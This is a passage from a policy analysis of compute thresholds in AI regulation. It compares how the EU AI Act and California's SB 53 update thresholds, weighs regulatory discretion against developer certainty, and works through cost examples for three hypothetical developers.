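| Earlier version of SB 53 | The attorney general, by regulation | Removed before the bill passed |
| SB 1047 | The Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Vetoed |
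| Executive Order 14110 | The secretary of commerce, who could replace the initial figure | Revoked |

The European procedure should be the faster of the two in force, but the Commission has been slow to use it. In July 2025, Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission was planning an update and would brief governments in September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave the threshold as 10^25 as of 27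 July 2026. Article 51 requires an amendment only "when necessary", so the Commission can wait.

California is bound to be slower. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page says the department's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. If legislators introduced a bill that month and the governor signed it in the autumn, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the act's limited scope and says its value depends on the state continuing to update its definition of "frontier".

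Changing a threshold slowly has some advantages, because developers plan large runs months ahead and a sudden change could impose duties they haven't budgeted for. A regulator can protect them by applying a new threshold only to runs that begin at least six months after the change is announced. Developers might rush to start runs before the deadline, but they could do that only once for each change.

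Both procedures are open to lobbying. Bertuzzi reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of the attorney general's power among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators at least vote in public, while a company can lobby an agency with less press attention.

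Combining the power to move the threshold with a yearly deadline would work better than either alone. The legislature could let an agency move the threshold up or down within fixed limits, such as a tenth of the original figure and ten times it. The agency would have to publish a decision with reasons every year, even if it left the threshold unchanged. The EU can move its threshold but has no yearly deadline, and California's department has a yearly deadline but can't move the threshold itself.

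### Does discretion only replace avoidance with uncertainty?

A developer under a fixed threshold knows its duties before it buys any chips, but it has to guess if a regulator can also designate models. An investor may hesitate to fund a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP if the Commission could impose the full European duties on it after release. This uncertainty hurts small companies most, because large ones can hire lawyers to estimate the risk. A government could also use designation to punish a company it dislikes.

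These are good reasons to restrict discretion, and the EU already does so in some ways. The Commission must apply published criteria, and the duties don't apply retroactively to a model that it adds under Annex XIII. Before rejecting a rebuttal, it has to give the provider a draft of its decision and access to the file. Legislators could go further by ruling out designation below a tenth of the main threshold unless the model derives from a much larger one. They could also let a developer ask, before training starts, for an answer that is binding as long as the finished model matches the description.

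Developers just below the threshold would still face some uncertainty. That is useful, because a developer that can't be sure of escaping the duties has less reason to limit its training. The lower limit on designation matters because this uncertainty would do more harm if it extended to every company that adapts a small model. A fixed threshold also gives less certainty than it seems to, since a developer near it already has to guess how a court would count synthetic data.

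### Three models under the full set of rules

Suppose a law requires notification and records starting at 10^25 operations, tests and incident reports starting at 3 × 10^25, and a safety framework and yearly audit starting at 10^26. The law also adds affiliates' compute together, bans splitting, and gives the regulator the powers of rebuttal and designation described above. Tests and incident reports cost $7 million, and the framework and audit cost $5 million. The replanning cost and profits are the same as before.

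A large company that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could stop just below 10^26. It would save $5 million on the framework and audit, but would lose $6.9 million in profit and spend $2 million on replanning, so it trains as planned. Only developers that had planned less than about 1.04 × 10^26 operations would still cut back, whereas a single threshold would lead those that had planned up to 1.15 × 10^26 to do so. The regulator would have test results for their models anyway, and could designate any model whose results were alarming.

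A second company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use, and sells a student model trained with 8 × 10^24. The student is below every compute threshold, but the teacher is not, so the company must notify the regulator of the teacher. The notification form should require the company to list the models trained on the teacher's output. The regulator can then test the student and designate it if it is nearly as capable as the teacher. This check fails if the teacher is instead available to customers and an unrelated company trains the student on its answers. The rules for counting compute would not connect the two models, so the regulator would have to notice the student from its benchmark results or an expert's warning.

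A start-up with $40 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It would have to halve its compute to get down to 10^26, so the rules are unlikely to change how much it trains. But they could bankrupt it, since complying in full would cost $12 million, or 30% of its revenue. The law should still require the tests and incident reports, because the model's danger doesn't depend on the company's sales, but postpone the framework and audit until the company grows. If the tests show that the model could help someone build a weapon, the regulator could use its power of designation to require the framework and audit immediately.
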